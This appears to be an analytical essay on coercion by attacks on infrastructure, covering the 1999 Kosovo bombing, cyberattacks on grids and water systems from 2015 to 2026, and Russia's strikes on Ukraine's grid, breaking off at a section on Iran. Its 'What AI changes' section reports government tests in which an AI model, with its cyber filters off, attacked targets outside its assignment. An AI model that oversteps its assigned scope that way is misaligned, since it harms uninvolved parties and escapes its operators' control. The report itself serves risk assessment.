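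Some airmen argued that heavy attacks on Belgrade from the first night would have ended the war in a quarter to a third of the time, or about three to four weeks. Hosmer doubts this. Milošević needed time to see that Russia would not save him and that the refugees had hardened Western opinion instead of dividing it. Destroying Belgrade early would also have left NATO with less to threaten, as Schelling had warned. In any case, the allies would not have agreed to start with such heavy attacks.

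### The invasion that nobody ordered

If Milošević mainly feared a ground invasion, Kosovo would be a case of denial, because an invasion would have taken the province from him by force. NATO had about 25,000 troops in Albania and Macedonia, and the United States was improving roads there that could carry tanks. Tony Blair, the British prime minister, openly called for a ground campaign, and President Clinton was due to discuss one with his generals on the day Milošević accepted the terms. The Russians had told Milošević that an invasion was coming, and his army was fortifying the likely routes.

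Germany and France opposed sending ground troops to fight in Kosovo, and Clinton's officials had repeatedly said they had no plans to do so. Western planners thought it would take two to three months to assemble a large enough force. Milošević could have waited several weeks to see whether the allies agreed on an invasion, but he did not. Stigler, in *A Clear Victory for Air Power*, concludes that continued and heavier bombing was the only military threat needed to make him accept NATO's terms. In his view, the signs of a coming invasion look persuasive only in hindsight.

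Stigler may separate the two threats too sharply. Byman and Waxman point out that air attacks made an invasion more likely because they lowered the losses NATO could expect. Milošević could have worried about the growing risk of an invasion even if he did not think one probable. An invasion might not have stopped at Kosovo, and troops in Belgrade would have endangered him personally. Clark seems to have accepted both explanations. He thought that the troops in the region had posed an implicit threat, but according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nine Myths About Kosovo*, he told Congress that the success of the air campaign was the one indispensable condition for victory.

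The KLA is a less convincing substitute for a NATO army. Refugees enlarged it, and its attacks forced Serb troops to gather in the open, where aircraft could hit them. B-52s may have killed several hundred such troops on 7 June, but Milošević had accepted NATO's terms four days earlier. The KLA never opened a secure supply route from Albania, and Serb forces could probably have beaten it even if the bombing had continued all summer. Belgrade was also seriously seeking a settlement through Moscow by mid-May, before the KLA's best results.

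### Russia changes sides

The change in Russia's position fits the date of the surrender better than any other possible cause. Milošević had counted on Moscow to pressure NATO. Instead, President Yeltsin decided that a longer war would damage Russia's relations with the West, and his envoy helped deliver the terms, which Milošević accepted within a day.

Losing Russia's support mattered because it took away Milošević's hope of better terms, much as the Soviet declaration of war had ended Japan's hope of mediation in 1945. The loss did not by itself hurt Serbia, since Russia had not been defending it from the bombing. Russia's shift was also partly a result of NATO's campaign. Hosmer thinks Yeltsin gave way because NATO stayed united and Moscow believed an invasion was near. So even if Milošević did not greatly fear an invasion himself, the threat may have influenced him through the Russians.

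NATO's unity was fragile, but Milošević's actions strengthened it. Hundreds of thousands of refugees made it difficult for reluctant governments, such as Germany's with its Green coalition partners, to call for a halt. Serb gunners shot down only two piloted allied aircraft, and NATO lost nobody in combat. Byman and Waxman treat Serbia's failure to hurt NATO as a condition for the other pressures to work. If the alliance had split in April, it would not have gone on to damage Serbia's power grid in May.

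They rank fear of unrest, the threat of invasion and the loss of Russian support as the most likely main reasons for the surrender, and think the bombing contributed to each. Hosmer puts the fear of heavier bombing first. Smith still considers the question unsettled in *Regime Change from the Sky* (2026). The evidence supports Hosmer on the part infrastructure played, but it doesn't show that the same bombing would have succeeded if Russia had kept backing Milošević.

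### A province in exchange for power

Serbia was unusually vulnerable to this kind of attack. It was industrial enough to depend on its power grid but too poor to rebuild it. Years of sanctions had left the government without foreign reserves, and repairs would have cost tens of billions of dollars. North Vietnam had needed much less electricity, and its allies had sent it more aid than the bombing cost it. Serbia had no comparable supplier, could not defend itself against high-flying aircraft, and faced an alliance of 19 countries that included the world's largest economy.

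Hosmer argues that Kosovo was a typical case. He says that Japan in 1945, North Korea and its allies in 1953, North Vietnam in 1973 and Iraq in 1991 also settled when their leaders saw no way to win, stop the bombing or get better terms, and feared future damage more than the concessions. The comparison is weaker than it looks because all of these countries, unlike Serbia, had been fighting large ground wars, and North Vietnam's terms had hardly changed since before the last bombing.

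NATO's demands were also limited enough for Milošević to accept. Kosovo mattered greatly to Serbs, but losing it did not end the Serbian state or oblige him to resign. The UN war crimes tribunal had indicted him on 27 May, yet NATO's terms did not require him to surrender to it. By Hosmer's account, he settled to preserve his own power, so the same bombing might well have failed if NATO had demanded that he step down.

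He kept that power for another 16 months. Smith attributes his fall mainly to politics within Serbia, although the war had contributed to it. In September 2000 Milošević lost an election he had expected to win and tried to falsify the result. Huge crowds filled Belgrade on 5 October, the police and the army would not crush them, and he resigned the next day.

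## Cyberattacks on power grids and pipelines, 2015–2026

On 23 December 2015 hackers blacked out part of western Ukraine without the aircraft that NATO had needed to black out Serbia in 1999. About 225,000 customers lost power, and engineers restored it within about six hours. States and criminals have since attacked the computers of power, fuel and water systems many times, but there is no public record of a national government changing its policy because of such an attack.

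### Hours of darkness

Ukraine was fighting Russian-backed separatists in 2015 when a cyberattack caused a blackout, which Western governments later blamed on Russian military intelligence. A second attack, on 17 December 2016, cut Kyiv's electricity consumption by about a fifth for just over an hour.

Attackers attempted a larger operation in Poland in December 2025, during snowstorms and freezing weather. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency team, describes attacks on more than 30 wind and solar farms and on a plant that heats the homes of almost half a million customers. The farms lost contact with the grid operators but kept generating, and security software stopped the attack on the heating plant. CERT Polska concluded that the Polish grid would have stayed stable even if all the farms had gone offline. Its *Follow-Up Report of the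 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) disclosed that attackers had also stopped a turbine at a smaller plant serving 50,000 residents, but the operators reacted quickly and nobody lost heating. The attackers had used much of the same infrastructure as a hacking group that the United States has linked to Russia's security service, the FSB.

The clearest case of 2026 was in Britain, where a minister confirmed in August that a cyber incident had affected a "small-scale energy generator". *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the Telegraph's sources said the plant was down for four days in July and blamed hackers linked to Iran, which the United States and Israel had been bombing since February. The government has not confirmed who was responsible. The loss had no noticeable effect on Britain's power supply.

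That same month, attackers hit more than 30 water systems in Minnesota. The Hacker News' *Coordinated Cyberattack Targets 30+ Minnesota Water Systems as One Plant Goes Offline* (2026) reports that Braham's water plant went offline and the town asked residents to use as little water as possible, while other towns kept their services running. The U.S. investigated whether Iran was responsible, according to CBS News' *U.S. investigating whether Iran was behind cyberattack on Minnesota water systems* (2026). Ynetnews' *Iranian hackers shut UK power plant for four days in unprecedented cyberattack* cites the Telegraph's count of similar attacks in 12 states. Some of these attacks caused flooding or low water pressure, and some authorities told people to boil their water.

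| Attack | What people lost | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Western Ukraine, December 2015 | Power for about 225,000 customers | Up to about six hours |
| Kyiv, December 2016 | About a fifth of the city's electricity | Just over an hour |
| Colonial Pipeline, United States, May 2021 | A pipeline carrying about 45 percent of the East Coast's fuel | Five days |
| Poland, December 2025 | No heating; one small plant's turbine stopped | Briefly |
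| British generator, July 2026 | No noticeable loss of supply | Reportedly four days at the plant |
| Minnesota, July 2026 | One town's water plant; automatic controls elsewhere | Varied |

The blackout in Caracas on 3 January 2026 does not belong in the table. It happened while American forces were seizing Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and President Trump attributed it to "a certain expertise that we have". Many news outlets took this to mean a cyberattack. But CyberScoop's *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan* describes bullet holes, wrecked equipment and fires at three or more substations, which experts thought enough to explain the outages. A Venezuelan engineer whose team was in the country said only a few areas lost power, most of them for a couple of hours. Hacking may have helped, but RUSI's *Layered Ambiguity* also finds its contribution unclear. In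 any case, the raid used brute force rather than coercion to seize Maduro.

### A threat that is hard to state

In *The Logic of Coercion in Cyberspace* (2017), the political scientists Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan asked whether hackers can meet Schelling's requirements of a clear demand, a believable threat and a believable promise to stop. The need for secrecy makes all three harder to meet. If a state announces that it can switch off a particular grid, the grid's operators will search for the intruders and shut them out, but if it says nothing, the target does not know it is under threat. An air force can display a bomber without losing it, whereas a hacker who demonstrates access to a power station will probably lose that access. Borghard and Lonergan concluded that cyber operations are a weak tool of coercion on their own and more useful alongside other kinds of pressure.

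The Telegraph suggested that the hackers in the British case might have wanted to demonstrate what they could do. If so, the demonstration attracted almost no public attention for a month. No public demand came with it, though Iran could have sent a private message without outsiders knowing. The British government responded by briefing energy companies on how to protect themselves.

Targets may also struggle to tell an attack from a breakdown. A run of failures in the United States in November 2026 included a daylong Microsoft outage and a nationwide halt to flights. Skinner (2026) reports in *What a doomsday cyberattack could look like* that officials found no evidence of malicious action and blamed the halted flights on old equipment. An attacker who wants a concession has to claim responsibility convincingly, which gives up the deniability that makes hacking attractive to states.

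In *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), the political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer argues that the effects have been modest because hackers can gain speed, intensity or control only at the expense of the others. They depend on systems that others designed and run, so they need time to learn how those systems behave. If they hurry, they make mistakes or get caught. If they aim for a bigger effect, they are more likely to be discovered early or to cause unintended damage. The two Ukrainian blackouts took many months to prepare and lasted a few hours.

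NotPetya, a destructive program that Western governments attributed to Russian military intelligence, spread quickly through Ukrainian companies in June 2017 and caused heavy damage. It also reached firms around the world, including some in Russia, and the US government put the total cost at more than $10 billion. Its makers could not have credibly promised Ukraine that they would stop the damage.

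Short blackouts barely change R in Pape's formula. For the hypothetical government described earlier, R started at 23. If a blackout of a few hours raises the harm of fighting on from 30 to 31, R falls to 22.1.

The blackouts have been short largely because crews could operate equipment by hand. In 2015 Ukrainian crews drove to the substations and switched the power back on manually. Plymouth, Minnesota, lost communications with two water towers and several sewage pumping stations but ran them manually. Help Net Security's *Coordinated cyberattack hits more than 30 Minnesota water utilities* (2026) reports that two days after the Minnesota attacks began, American, Australian, British and Canadian agencies advised operators to prepare to cut vital systems off from their other networks and keep them running, by hand if necessary. Manual control works well when crews have only a few sites to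 visit. A utility with hundreds of unstaffed sites would run short of people, which is the effect Warden wanted from parallel warfare.

### Cyberattacks and the fighting in Ukraine

*Invisible Digital Front* (2019), by Nadiya Kostyuk and Yuri Zhukov, tested whether cyberattacks influenced the fighting in Ukraine. It used data on about 1,800 cyberattacks by the two sides between 2014 and 2016 and more than 26,000 acts of physical violence. It found that a rise in one side's cyberattacks had little or no effect on the other side's fighting. Physical attacks did provoke physical responses, so the method could detect a reaction where there was one. Data from the Syrian civil war gave a similar result.

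Most of the attacks in the data were minor, such as flooding a website with traffic until it failed. The study therefore provides good evidence about everyday hacking in wartime but little evidence about the effects of a long national blackout. It also measured fighting, so it could miss political concessions by a government whose troops kept firing as much as before.

From 2022, Russia relied mainly on missiles and drones to deprive Ukraine of electricity. In December 2026, hackers defaced the website of Kyiv's electricity distributor, which residents were using to cope with long power cuts. Russian strikes had caused the cuts themselves (Antoniuk, 2026, *Russian hackers target Kyiv electric utility website amid widespread power outages*).

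### Ransomware

Criminals coerce victims through computers every day, often successfully. They use ransomware to lock a victim's files, then demand payment to unlock them. On 7 May 2021 a gang called DarkSide attacked the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carried about 45 percent of the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company shut down the pipeline, partly for fear that the attack would spread. It paid about $4.4 million in bitcoin within about a day and restarted the pipeline on 12 May. By then thousands of filling stations had run dry, largely because of panic buying.

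The payment fits Pape's formula easily. The ransom was small compared with what each day of closure cost the company, so B was small and C was large. The gang demanded a single sum, and it could announce itself without losing its advantage because the files were already locked. Its promise was also fairly believable, since future victims will not pay a gang known to cheat. A government asked to give up a province has none of these reasons to comply.

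The unlocking tool that DarkSide gave Colonial was so slow that the company relied on its own backups. DarkSide said it only wanted money and had not meant to cause problems for society, but it soon lost access to its servers and announced that it was closing. The US government recovered most of the bitcoin Colonial had paid. A gang that disrupts a whole region makes an enemy of a state, which gives criminals some reason to keep both the damage and the ransom demand small.

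*Network intrusion disrupts Sangre de Cristo Electric Association services in Colorado* (Topping, 2026) describes an attack that disrupted billing and telephones at a rural electricity cooperative. A group called INC Ransom claimed to have stolen data and threatened further disruption.

### Access held in reserve

A state can also break into a grid without disrupting it right away. In February 2024 American agencies warned that Chinese state hackers, known as Volt Typhoon, had entered the networks of communications, energy, transport and water companies, and had kept access to some of them for at least five years. The agencies believed the hackers were preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis or war. China denied the accusation. The United States has reportedly made similar preparations, including a plan to disable parts of Iran's power grid if the nuclear talks of the early 2010s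 failed.

Schelling thought threats worked best when they were not carried out, but the target has to know about them. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials had made indirect remarks at a meeting in Geneva, which the Americans understood as an admission of the intrusions and a warning over Taiwan. If they were right, China turned the intrusions into a threat only after the United States had found some of them and begun removing them. The access may have been meant mainly for war, to slow the movement of American troops and supplies, a strategy of denial that would work best if the access stayed secret.

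The United States had avoided a large-scale breach of its grid as of March 2026, although a senior energy official said the threat was growing (McDonnell 2026, *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks*). This record does not show how much damage the strongest states could do, because they have had good reasons not to try and the known attacks come mostly from countries and gangs willing to be caught.

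### What AI changes

GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, from a research organisation that studies AI policy, asks what it would take to cause $100 billion of damage. GovAI estimates that about 100 million people would have to lose power for roughly a week, which is four orders of magnitude more disruption than any cyberattack on a grid has caused. A rough comparison with Ukraine in 2015 gives the same answer:

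(100 million × 168 hours) ÷ (225,000 × 6 hours) ≈ 12,400

This ratio counts each Ukrainian customer as one person. Most customers were households, so the true ratio is probably nearer 5,000, which barely affects the conclusion.

In 2015, the insurance market Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge described a similarly large blackout, in which a hypothetical attack left 93 million Americans without power. Insurance Journal reported that losses in this scenario could reach a trillion dollars. In an older analysis, the Council on Foreign Relations judged that security measures were unlikely to stop a determined and capable attacker. GovAI's assessment is largely consistent with this, as it found no single technical obstacle that would prevent the attack. In its view, the binding constraint is the operational capacity to combine many different skills in attacks on dozens to hundreds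 of targets. Breaking into one utility is much easier than breaking into a hundred and keeping them all down while thousands of engineers work to restart them.

GovAI considers an attack causing $100 billion of damage a poor trigger for expensive safeguards on AI models. An AI that enabled unskilled people to carry it out would probably pose worse dangers in other fields first. The leading states may already be capable of such an attack, but fear retaliation. Attacks causing $10 billion of damage look qualitatively easier, and GovAI thinks they may make a more useful warning threshold.

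AI models have meanwhile become much better at hacking. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) names GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety framework. The 2025 version of that framework reserved this level for models that could, for example, plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal. OpenAI restricts the full capabilities to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced requests.

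In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported rapid progress in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* In September it published tests of an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the company's cyber filters switched off. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, September 2026) reports that in 29.2 percent of simulated runs, the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment through software those targets relied on. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3 percent.

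These results show that skill at breaking in is becoming less scarce. They are weaker evidence about GovAI's constraint, because neither the classification nor the simulation shows that a model could keep hundreds of real power facilities offline for a week while people tried to restore them. An attacker also can't fully rehearse how damaged equipment will behave.

AI might loosen that constraint too. In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) point out that a software agent can keep copying itself, unlike a rogue tank, which soon runs out of fuel and ammunition. They expect states to build such agents to threaten electricity, fuel and water, and perhaps to retaliate automatically if their leaders are killed. In 2025 they knew of no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous agent, and they thought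 agents were weakest at making independent decisions during the final stage of an attack. The British tests suggest that agents have since improved at this. If many copies of a model could each study a different utility, attackers would need far fewer skilled people, and Maschmeyer's trade-off between speed and intensity would become less severe.

However, attacks could become harder to control. The agents in the British tests attacked targets nobody had assigned to them. A state that used such agents against a rival's grid might black out a neutral country or be unable to call them off. This would matter more to an attacker who had to promise to stop than to one who only wanted the power to fail.

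## Ukraine's power grid, 2022–2026

Hackers blacked out parts of Ukraine for a few hours in 2015 and 2016. Since October 2022, Russian missiles and drones have repeatedly left much of the country without electricity for many hours a day. Ukraine has not accepted Russia's terms, and its badly damaged grid still works. Russia began a fifth winter campaign of attacks in the autumn of 2026, and the outcome was still unknown in early December.

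### How a grid fails

High-voltage lines carry electricity long distances from power stations to substations, where transformers lower the voltage for local networks. A city can lose power because the country generates too little electricity or because damaged lines and substations can't deliver it. Kyiv is vulnerable to both problems. Its own power plants are easy to hit, and it relies on a few large substations for electricity from elsewhere, including from nuclear plants in the west. Ukraine's three working nuclear plants generate about 60 percent of its electricity.

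All the large generators on the grid turn in step, which keeps the current at 50 cycles a second. If a missile knocks out a power station, the other generators have to carry its load, and they slow down slightly. Automatic switches then disconnect some customers to bring demand back in line with supply. If the frequency keeps falling, more generators shut down automatically to avoid damage, which worsens the shortage and can black out the whole country.

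To prevent such a collapse, the grid operator, Ukrenergo, cuts demand. Under scheduled outages, groups of customers lose power in turn, usually with a day's notice. If a new strike or a cold spell upsets the balance between supply and demand, Ukrenergo orders emergency outages and the schedule no longer applies. Many of the hours Ukrainians spend without power are therefore due to rationing, which keeps the rest of the system running.

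Most households in Ukrainian cities get heat and hot water through pipes from central plants. Many of these plants also generate electricity, so one missile can cut off both. Even if the boilers are undamaged, the pumps that circulate the water need electricity, and in hard frost, still water can freeze and burst the pipes. Tall buildings also need pumps for drinking water. ABC News' *Russian attacks on Ukraine's energy grid intensify ahead of winter* (2026) describes a Kyiv apartment block that loses heat, gas and water whenever the power fails.

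### The first three winters

Russia began mass strikes on the grid on 10 October 2022, firing cruise missiles and Iranian-designed drones mainly at substations and power stations. By early November the strikes had destroyed about 40 percent of the energy system, according to Zougla's *Ο δήμαρχος Κιέβου Βιτάλι Κλίτσκο προειδοποιεί για εκκενώσεις της πόλης*. Dnevnik's *Кличко не изключи пълната евакуация на Киев* (2022) reports that 4.5 million people were without power. Kyiv officials prepared at least 1,000 heated shelters and considered evacuating the city's three million people if the grid failed completely. On 23 November a mass attack disconnected all the working nuclear plants and blacked out most of the country, but engineers reconnected the plants within days.

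The following winter was quieter until March 2024, when Russia shifted its attacks to the power stations themselves. Ukraine lost about 9 gigawatts of generating capacity that spring, and the worst outages came in the summer, when hot weather raised demand. Large attacks resumed in November 2024, but the weather was mild and the power cuts were shorter than many people had feared.

### The winter of 2025–26

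The next winter was Ukraine's coldest since 2010, according to UN News (2026). Interfax-Ukraine's *UN records rise in civilian casualties from Russian infrastructure strikes* reports that the UN human rights office counted at least 423 attacks on electricity facilities and at least 74 on thermal power plants and other heating facilities between October 2025 and March 2026. Kyiv Independent's *Russia turns to new tactics to destroy Ukraine’s energy grid* puts the losses at 9 gigawatts of generation and more than half of the country's gas production.

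The project Green Deal Ukraine estimated that conventional power stations could supply only 10.5 to 12 gigawatts at the height of the attacks, while peak demand was about 18 gigawatts (report summarised in UA.News' *Russia has carried out nearly 5,800 attacks on Ukraine's power grid*). The remaining third to two-fifths of peak demand had to come from other sources or go unmet.

Suppose, for illustration, that hospitals, waterworks and other protected users needed 4 of the 18 gigawatts. Everyone else would want 14 gigawatts and get between 6.5 and 8. If they shared the shortage equally and demand stayed at its peak all day, each would spend 10 to 13 hours a day without power. In practice, imported electricity and lower demand at night shortened the cuts, while damage to local networks lengthened them. The UN human rights office found, in a report published by United Nations in Ukraine, that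 people at times had power for only a couple of hours a day.

The attacks also hit central heating systematically and repeatedly. According to Global Issues' *Systemic Infrastructure Attacks Push Ukraine Into Its Deepest Humanitarian Emergency Yet* (2026), one attack in January left 5,635 Kyiv apartment buildings without heat, about 80 percent of which had only just got it back after an attack on 9 January. The part of Dnipro east of the river went five days without electricity, while temperatures fell as low as −15°C in some of the regions under attack (Euromaidan Press' *2025 was deadliest year for Ukrainian civilians since 2022*). UN monitors reported in February that the loss of power, heat and water had affected millions.

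A UN commission of inquiry concluded in October 2026 that Russia's attacks on the energy system were war crimes and crimes against humanity. Mediafax's *ONU declară atacurile Rusiei asupra infrastructurii energetice a Ucrainei crime de război* reports that the commission drew on testimony from 255 people across the inquiry and found a deliberate state policy of depriving civilians of essential services. One man in Kyiv tried to stay awake at night because he feared freezing to death in his sleep. The commission also looked at Ukrainian attacks on Russian energy facilities, but Russia would not let it in to investigate their effects.

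The UN human rights office warned in June that Ukraine could not fully restore its generating capacity before the next winter.

### The attacks since September 2026

Russia began a new campaign against the grid in late September. Ukraine's energy ministry counted about 200 hits on electricity facilities in the week of 5–11 October. On 3 November Russia launched its biggest attack of the year on the energy system, hitting facilities in ten regions and stopping three thermal power plants (Kyiv Independent's *Russia unleashes biggest mass attack on Ukraine's energy this year*). By 25 November some regions had no power for up to 16 hours a day, according to LB.ua's *Перші морози та посилені російські атаки. Чи витримає енергетика України нові випробування* (2026). Ukrinform's *Лише за три дні зими РФ завдала понад 40 ударів по енергетиці* (2026) reports more than 40 further strikes in the first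 three days of December.

Russia now makes wider use of jet-powered drones, which were uncommon the winter before and fly too fast for many of Ukraine's defences. They cost less than missiles, so Russia can afford to use them on small transformers and local generators. It has fitted some with warheads designed to bring down pylons, and has also attacked the railways that deliver coal. Russia concentrates its strikes on substations, including those that route power between regions, and often hits the same place again. Mukhina reports in *Russia is trying to break Ukraine’s power grid before winter* (2026) that repeat strikes are damaging equipment before crews can finish repairing it. American bombers used the same method to keep the Leuna oil plant almost idle in 1944.

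In early October the *New York Times* described a Russian plan to freeze Ukraine's population. The Radio Svoboda investigative programme *Schemes* then obtained an incomplete copy from sources in Ukraine's defence forces. The document, dated August 2026, lists about 60 targets whose loss would deprive major cities of electricity, heat, water and sewage services. TSN's *Від Києва до Франківська* reports that the planners expected to need up to 770 drones, 170 heavy bombs and 75 ballistic missiles. They calculated that hitting 12 substations could stop up to 90 percent of the electricity supply in Kyiv, Kharkiv and Odesa.

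Oleksandr Kharchenko, a Ukrainian energy analyst, said that the document was not an order to attack and that similar ones had existed since at least 2023. Another Ukrainian source thought the Russian military had written it to justify ordering more weapons. The plan called for about 1,000 weapons in all. By 21 November, Ukraine's energy ministry had counted more than 1,000 strikes since September, yet the cities still had power for part of the day. This does not disprove the plan's calculation, because many of those strikes hit other targets. But cutting off 90 percent of a city's electricity for one night is much easier than keeping it off all winter while engineers repair the damage.

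According to EMPR, the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, believes Ukraine's battlefield gains in 2026 pushed President Putin towards seeking capitulation through a winter of strikes. If so, Russia turned to punishment because its ground war was going badly.

The Ukrainian think tank DiXi Group expects a shortage this winter whatever happens. Its scenarios, reported in UA.News' *Analysts say Ukraine will face an electricity shortage this winter* (2026), cover November to March:

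| Scenario | Largest shortage | Hours with a shortage |
|---|---|---|
| Mild weather, no major new losses | 2.57 GW | 8 percent |
| Heavier attacks and new losses | 5.67 GW | 68 percent |
| New losses and three days of −20°C | 6.67 GW | Not given |

The first two scenarios differ from each other much more than the last two do, so the forecast depends more on the attacks than on the weather.

### Protection and repair

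Ukraine has built concrete shelters around its substations, which protect them fairly well from drones but not from ballistic missiles. Power lines are hard to shelter, but crews can usually repair one within 24 hours, while substation repairs are more complicated. Utilities also keep reserves of transformers and other parts, some of them from abroad. In November the energy company DTEK restored power to nearly 8 million households in Kyiv and four regions, according to UA.News' *DTEK Explains the Increase in Power Outages in Kyiv* (2026). That total probably counts many homes more than once because they lost power several times.

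Ukraine is running short of the people and parts it needs for repairs. Managers and experts interviewed for the Green Deal Ukraine report estimated that critical facilities lacked 25 to 30 percent of the staff they needed. Crews have to leave their sites during air-raid alerts, so even a drone that hits nothing can delay a repair. Large equipment takes a long time to manufacture and deliver. Strikes on factories have also shut down Ukraine's steel industry, and its largest steel company warns that the stocks used to rebuild pylons are slowly running out.

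Small generators also offer protection, because a town with enough of them can disconnect from the national grid and run as an "island", powering at least its hospitals, pumps and heating. An attacker then has to find and hit many small plants instead of a few large ones. But an island has to balance its own supply and demand with few generators to fall back on. The Green Deal Ukraine report found that Ukraine was not yet making full use of local generation. Kyiv has too little backup capacity, which the Kyiv Independent blames on political infighting and lack of money. Cheap jet-powered drones also reduce the protection small plants offer, by making it practical to attack them one by one.

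### Leaving Kyiv

Many people have left Kyiv for the winter, but nobody knows how many. A property website found more flats to rent in Kyiv in September and fewer in several western cities, which suggests that tenants were moving west. América TeVé's *¿Quedarse o irse?* describes a mother taking her young son to Albania until spring while her husband, a soldier since 2022, stays to fight. In a September survey by the research company Gradus, 40 percent of Ukrainians were considering moving if living conditions got worse, 35 percent were not and 25 percent were undecided (Digi24's *Mulți locuitori din Kiev se pregătesc să plece înainte de iarnă*).

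Kyiv's mayor, Vitali Klitschko, has advised people to leave temporarily if they can, but refuses to call for a full evacuation because he thinks Putin wants Ukraine's cities empty (Glavred's *Київ під загрозою енергетичної ізоляції*). Families can leave for warmth without accepting Russia's demands, just as British families slept outside Plymouth and Hull in 1941 to escape the bombing without asking for peace. A long exodus could still hurt Ukraine by removing workers, taxpayers and future soldiers, even if everyone who left supported continuing the war.

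### Readiness to concede

Since May 2022, the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology (KIIS) has asked whether Ukraine could give up some territory to reach peace sooner and keep its independence. Re:Russia (2024) reports the first results, and The Express Tribune's *32% of Ukrainians willing to concede territory for quick peace, poll finds* reports those for 2024. Interfax-Ukraine's *Most Ukrainians oppose territorial concessions in war with Russia* and *53% of Ukrainians oppose territorial concessions* report the two results from late 2025.

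In January 2026 KIIS began asking about a deal in which Ukraine would withdraw from the part of the eastern Donbas region that it still holds, including the cities of Kramatorsk and Sloviansk, in return for security guarantees from the United States and Europe. Novinite's *52% of Ukrainians Reject Giving Up Donbas, 40% Open to Concessions* reports the January answers, and Interfax-Ukraine's *Majority of Ukrainians oppose ceding Donbas for security guarantees* (2026) reports the October answers.

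In late October 2026, KIIS also asked what Ukraine should do if Russia tried to leave people without light, heat and sewage services that winter. *Російські удари по Україні, українські удари по російських НПЗ та довіра Президенту* (Hrushetsky, 2026) reports that 76 percent wanted to continue armed resistance and 15 percent would accept any Russian demands, even if that looked like capitulation.

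| Date | Concession | Against | Willing to consider or accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | Some territory, for peace and independence | Over 80% | 8–10% |
| 2024 | Same | Not given | 32% |
| Early October 2025 | Same | 54% | 38% |
| Late 2025 | Same | 53% | 33% |
| 23–29 January 2026 | Rest of the Donbas, for security guarantees | 52% | 40% |
| 8–16 October 2026 | Same | 61% | 35% |
| 16–25 October 2026 | Any Russian demands, if the grid is under attack | 76% | 15% |

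Ukrainians became considerably more willing to give up some land between 2022 and 2024. The strikes may have contributed, but Ukraine's counteroffensive had also failed in 2023, and its army was struggling by 2024. Some survey respondents who accepted territorial losses meant only that Ukraine should postpone recovering the land.

The answers about the Donbas give little support to the idea that hardship produces concessions. Opposition to withdrawal was higher in October, when the attacks were growing again, than in January, during the hardest winter. But KIIS first asked this question in January, so nobody knows whether the cold had already made some people more willing to withdraw.

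The share of people who said they would endure the war for as long as necessary fell after that winter. It was 65 percent in January. In April it was no higher than 61 percent in any region and below 50 percent in most. By late October it was back to 63 percent nationally. People may have felt the strain most once the immediate emergency had passed, as CIA analysts had suspected in North Vietnam. Ukraine's gains at the front may also explain the recovery.

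Poll results depend heavily on how the question is worded. RBC-Ukraine reported that in late 2025 only 39 percent of Ukrainians accepted freezing the front line without recognising Russia's claims. Yet Protothema's *3/4 of Ukrainians reject major territorial concessions to Russia, poll shows* reports a December survey in which 72 percent were ready for a deal that froze the front. KIIS has found that people accept more if a deal also includes security guarantees.

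Many Ukrainians are tired of the war but do not want to surrender. In a Rating Group poll of 25–26 November 2026, 50 percent said peace mattered more than any victory, and 40 percent took the opposite view. But h.ua's *72% українців хочуть референдум щодо можливих територіальних поступок* (2026) reports that 72 percent wanted a referendum on any territorial concessions. Earlier that month, President Zelensky's government offered a ceasefire along the current front line, which he called a very large compromise. Russia's demand for more land goes well beyond that offer.

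These telephone polls cover only people in government-controlled territory. They leave out anyone who went abroad after the invasion, and KIIS warns that war adds errors beyond the usual margin. Some people may be reluctant to tell a stranger that they favour surrender, and long power cuts can make the worst-affected people hard to reach by phone. In Kyiv, 84 percent wanted to resist even without light, heat and sewage services, compared with 58 percent in the east. The regional samples are small, though, and some of Kyiv's most exhausted residents may already have left, as probably happened in the German towns surveyed in 1945. Correcting for these problems would probably not turn the 76 percent majority into a minority, but they make small changes between surveys unreliable.

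A survey experiment gives a better idea of the trade-offs people are willing to make. In July 2022 the political scientists Janina Dill, Marnie Howlett and Carl Müller-Crepon asked about 1,160 Ukrainians to choose between hypothetical strategies that differed in expected deaths, the risk of a nuclear attack, and the territory and independence Ukraine would keep. Respondents strongly preferred strategies that preserved independence and territory, even if concessions would save many lives. However, they did not have to live with the consequences of their choices, and the experiment took place before the first winter of blackouts.

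Pape's formula is consistent with this resistance if people expect surrender to harm them further. Russia Matters (2026), which republished an analysis of the January surveys, attributes the high level of resistance to a widespread belief that Russia is trying to destroy the Ukrainian nation and state. Someone who believes that may endure a very cold winter to avoid Russian rule.

### Effects on the war itself

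Opinion polls measure people's will to keep fighting but not their means to do so. Ukrenergo has restricted electricity for industry as well as homes, and Russia has also attacked fuel stations, warehouses, data centres and bridges. These attacks can slow arms production and the movement of supplies. Air-defence missiles used to protect a substation are also unavailable to protect soldiers, much as air defence tied up German weapons and people in the Second World War.

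The size of these effects is unclear. If the Institute for the Study of War is right that Ukraine gained ground in 2026, the hardest winter did not cripple its army, though the army might have gained more with a working grid. Oleksandr Danylyuk, an analyst at the British defence institute RUSI, told ABC News that Russia aimed to cause cumulative economic damage and destabilise cities. Such damage might take years to become militarily important.

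The military case for attacking Ukraine's electricity is mixed by Griffith's criteria. The war has lasted long enough for lost production to matter, but Ukraine also receives weapons from foreign factories that Russia has not bombed.

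## Iran under missiles and bombs, 1985–1988 and 2025–2026

Iraq hit Tehran with missiles in the spring of 1988, and that July Iran accepted a ceasefire it had refused for a year. In 2026 the United States and Israel killed Iran's supreme leader on the first day of a far heavier campaign, but by early December Iran had not accepted their terms.

### The War of the Cities

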